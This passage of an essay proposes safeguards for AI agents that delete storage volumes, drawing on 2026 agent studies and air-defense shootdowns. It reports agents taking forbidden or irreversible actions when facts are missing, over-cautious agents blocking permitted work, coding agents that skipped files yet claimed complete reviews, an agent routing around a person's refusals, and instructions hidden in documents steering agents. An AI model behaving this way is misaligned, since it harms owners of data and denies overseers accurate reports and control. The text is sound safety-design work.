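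That record should distinguish kinds of missing evidence. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives each required item one of four statuses: the search found a value, the search worked but found nothing, the search failed, or the result is out of date. An agent that lacks a required item must either hold off or pass the decision to a person, and must name the missing item. A search that found nothing counts as proof of absence only if the source covers everything it should. For example, an empty access log shows that a volume is unused only if the log records every kind of access.

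In *EpiSEM-Bench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when such facts are missing. They gave ten models 300 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair made the same request, but the rules allowed the action in one and forbade it in the other. One request was to delete a retired database. In the forbidden version, the latest backup had failed and the last good one was 13 days old, past the six-day limit. The researchers then hid facts such as the backup's age, without telling the agent anything false. In a further test, the agent could query an independent audit tool for the missing facts.

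| Model | Took a forbidden action with all the facts | With facts missing | With an audit tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 3.0% | 21.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 33.3% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.0% | 45.7% | 9.3% |

The column for missing facts overstates the increase, because it counts a task if the agent failed even one of several tests with different facts hidden. GPT-6-Luna took the forbidden action in only 7.9% of those tests on average. It was also very cautious, and completed only 51% of the allowed actions even when it had all the facts. With the audit tool, GPT-6-Luna looked up the missing facts and then chose correctly in both versions 30.5% of the time, compared with 58.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

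Treating missing evidence as unknown therefore prevents some legitimate work. Hossain's team also saw this when they let their monitoring program block actions automatically. With incomplete records, blocking every "unknown" reduced one agent's completion of harmless tasks from 87% with no blocking to 77%.

Agents also need to be told when the data they receive is faulty, because they often don't notice by themselves. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced communication faults into teams of agents over more than 29,000 runs. When a message carrying evidence never arrived and the task failed, there was always an immediate sign of trouble, but when the message arrived with some of its evidence missing, 76.2% of the failures gave no such sign. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern in five agent setups, which passed 92% of tests in which a tool malfunctioned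 but about 48% of those in which it returned bad data.

Having a tool attach a fault report is therefore safer than relying on an agent to spot the fault. An access log with two missing days should come with a notice about the gap, and each agent should have to pass the notice on. The main drawback is that people will stop reading the warnings if nearly every result comes with one.

### Deleting the right volume

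If the Navy's network had never reused track numbers, a query for 4474 would have returned nothing, and the operator would probably have looked for the new number. Permanent identifiers require little more than longer numbers and a record of retired ones.

They do not help an agent that picks the wrong target. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested agents on ambiguous requests, such as emailing "Alex" when several people had that name. The agents always chose the right tool, but those that acted directly chose the wrong person, file or record in 24% to 26% of runs. Requiring agents to settle on one specific target or ask the user eliminated these mistakes, but the agents then completed fewer tasks without help. The researchers built the tasks to be confusing, so everyday error rates should be lower.

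Identifiers can also stop an agent from repeating an action. When a request times out, the action may still have gone through, so *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking the result before trying again. A system can also number each request so that it recognizes repeats. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 96 repeated requests in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, and none caused a duplicate action.

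Even the right target can change after an agent checks it. If an agent checks a volume at noon and deletes it at 12:05, it can destroy a file that somebody saved at 12:03. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built 66 tasks to test agents for this weakness. Three fixes together, including a program that watched for changes, reduced the share of runs with the weakness only from 12% to 8%.

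A database can close the gap by making the check part of the deletion. Zheng and colleagues set up 36 runs in which another program changed the data between the last check and the agent's action. Every method that relied only on earlier checks allowed the same 12 harmful changes. When the database checked all the conditions at the moment of the change, it allowed none in 216 runs. Some systems can't do this, but a check just before the action still shortens the gap.

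The check also has to test the right conditions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, compared two kinds of check. The most cautious check would block the action after any change to the record or its surroundings, but even one limited to the record's version number blocked 80% of the cases in which the change was harmless. A check of only the conditions that made the action safe blocked none of those cases, but it let through all five hazards that the conditions left out. For example, a rule that allows a volume to be deleted if nobody has opened it for 90 days will not protect one that a court has ordered the company to keep.

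### Lifting a hold without acting

After an agent's access is restored, it should still be unable to act until somebody approves a particular action, unlike Patriot's launchers after the order that readied them in April 2003. *Cordon* (2026) describes one such design, which holds actions that affect the outside world until the system has validated them and then releases them in a separate "commit" step.

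The extra step takes time, which matters in an emergency, and actions can go out of date while they wait for approval. An approval should therefore list the exact volumes it covers and lapse if any of them changes, much as Zheng and colleagues recommend for checks in general.

### Reviewers with their own evidence

The same study of commit gates is the best test of whether a reviewer needs a separate data source. Two AI reviewers both had to approve an action, and the researchers varied whether the reviewers were different models and whether one had an independent data source.

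| Reviewers | Unsafe actions approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, shared source | 74.2% |
| Different models, shared source | 62.9% |
| Same model, one independent source | 33.3% |
| Different models, one independent source | 22.9% |

An independent source helped far more than a different model and involved a better tradeoff. Once the reviewers had an independent source, using a different model for one of them reduced unsafe actions from 14.7% of all cases to 10.1%. But it also cut the share of cases the system handled safely without a person from 45.3% to 27.5%, because one of the models rejected a lot of good work.

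The source has to be truly separate. When all the sources were out of date, even different models with separate sources approved 41.4% of unsafe actions. The reviewers must also be able to judge what they see. The small models in this study judged poorly in a test with financial documents, and the independent source gave no advantage, so a company should test a reviewer on its own data before paying for a second source.

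Sending the same evidence by two routes can also help. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, teams whose final agent also received the evidence directly completed 53% of tasks despite communication faults, compared with about 3% for teams without this second route. The test was favorable because the planted faults never affected the copy sent by the direct route.

A reviewer with a separate source can still defer to the first answer, as the captain of the Sides did. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) also counts it as independence when the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work, and when it does not rank below the author. Reviewers should also report what they checked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped some of the files they had to review. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did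 not mention the skipped files.

### Halting the chain, and practicing it

Any agent or person who sees a serious problem should be able to stop the action without first persuading the others. But agents often fail to stop when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks in which the agent should act in one version and stop or ask a question in the other. The best model got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

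In tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the agents that failed to stop had already seen that reason. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. The tests ran in spring 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better, although skill at completing tasks did not predict skill at stopping in these tests. For now, designers should put the halt in software outside the agent, so that a warning from any stage blocks the deletion even if the deleting agent would have ignored it.

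One broken stage can stop the whole pipeline. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of AI agents searching for mathematical proofs, traced a failure of its checking system to two rules that each seem sensible alone. An error in a reviewer counted as a rejection, and every reviewer had to approve, so a software fault could block a proof. The pipeline should record whether a halt came from a reviewer's rejection or a malfunction, and someone must have the authority to lift it.

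Rehearsals can show whether these measures work. Netflix became known for deliberately breaking parts of its own running systems to see whether the rest would keep working, a practice called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to AI agents. The storage company could add volumes it knows are in use to the list of flagged volumes and measure what share of them the reviewers catch.

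Planted errors take reviewers' time and can cause real damage if nobody catches them. The company should plant copies of volumes, never the originals. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reduces the risk by tagging each planted response. But reviewers must not see the tag, or the rehearsal will only measure how well they recognize a test.

### Where the comparison fails

The evidence from air defense is thin, consisting mainly of five shootdowns that investigators studied because they went wrong. It can therefore suggest where to put a check, but not how many errors the check would catch. The experiments with agents are better evidence of how many it would catch, though they used small models and artificial tasks.

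Air defense crews also face enemies and very short deadlines. By contrast, a company that deletes an unused volume a week late pays for another week of storage. Waiting adds almost no danger in that case, so by the earlier calculation, almost any chance of exposing a mistake justifies the delay. But some pipelines do have attackers. In Hossain's scenarios, instructions hidden in a document could steer the agent. Attackers could also abuse the power to halt a pipeline, much as an enemy might jam the radio of a crew that needs permission to fire.

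Pipelines are easier to study than control rooms because engineers can record everything an agent reads and writes, including every handoff. They can then rerun a case with one thing changed, as both studies by Zheng's team did when they replayed identical proposals under different checks. They can also undo many of an agent's actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system, STRATUS, in which an "undo agent" keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them if the situation gets worse.

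Mistakes are harder to catch when an agent acts at scale. More than a minute passed between the Gettysburg's two launches, but the deleting agent could work through all 70 flags in seconds. If a company uses one model throughout, its mistakes may also be related. For example, if the model tends to treat any volume with "old" in its name as unused, the 50 wrong flags could include both an archive and its only backup, and a reviewer running the same model might approve both deletions. Unlike a ship under missile attack, the company can wait, so it could limit the agent to five deletions a day to give people time to notice a pattern.

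### Which actions need a hold

The main objection to these measures is that they slow the pipeline down. While a response agent waits for approval, an intruder may finish copying a database. More requests may also make reviewers less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code approved more of it as they gained experience. The study does not settle whether they had grown tired, because the code may have improved. The median time before a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, possibly because work was piling up.

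It is best to require holds only for actions that nobody can undo. *MemTX* (2026) blocks irreversible actions while relevant information is still tentative, but allows reversible ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. The hold should cover every way of reaching the same result. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on using another approach.

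The storage company could first block access to all 70 volumes for 30 days while keeping the data. If the owners of 45 of the 50 wrongly flagged volumes complained, the reviewer would have only 25 left to check, including five still in use. A reviewer who caught 90% of the remaining mistakes would miss an average of half a volume instead of five.

That estimate is probably too optimistic. Volumes that nobody misses for a month are likely to be rarely used, such as those holding yearly tax records, and a check of current use could easily overlook them too. Both checks would then fail on the same volumes. Waiting longer would help, and so would asking each owner.

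Actions are also hard to divide into reversible and irreversible. *POLAR* treats reversibility as a matter of degree. The company can restore access to a blocked volume in seconds, but it may not recover the orders it lost in the meantime.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. In the network-guarding example, an administrator can reconnect a server but can't undo the theft of a database. The response agent should therefore be free to cut off most servers immediately and have a person review the decision afterward. The storage company has the opposite problem, because its data is safe while the agent waits but may be permanently lost once the agent acts.
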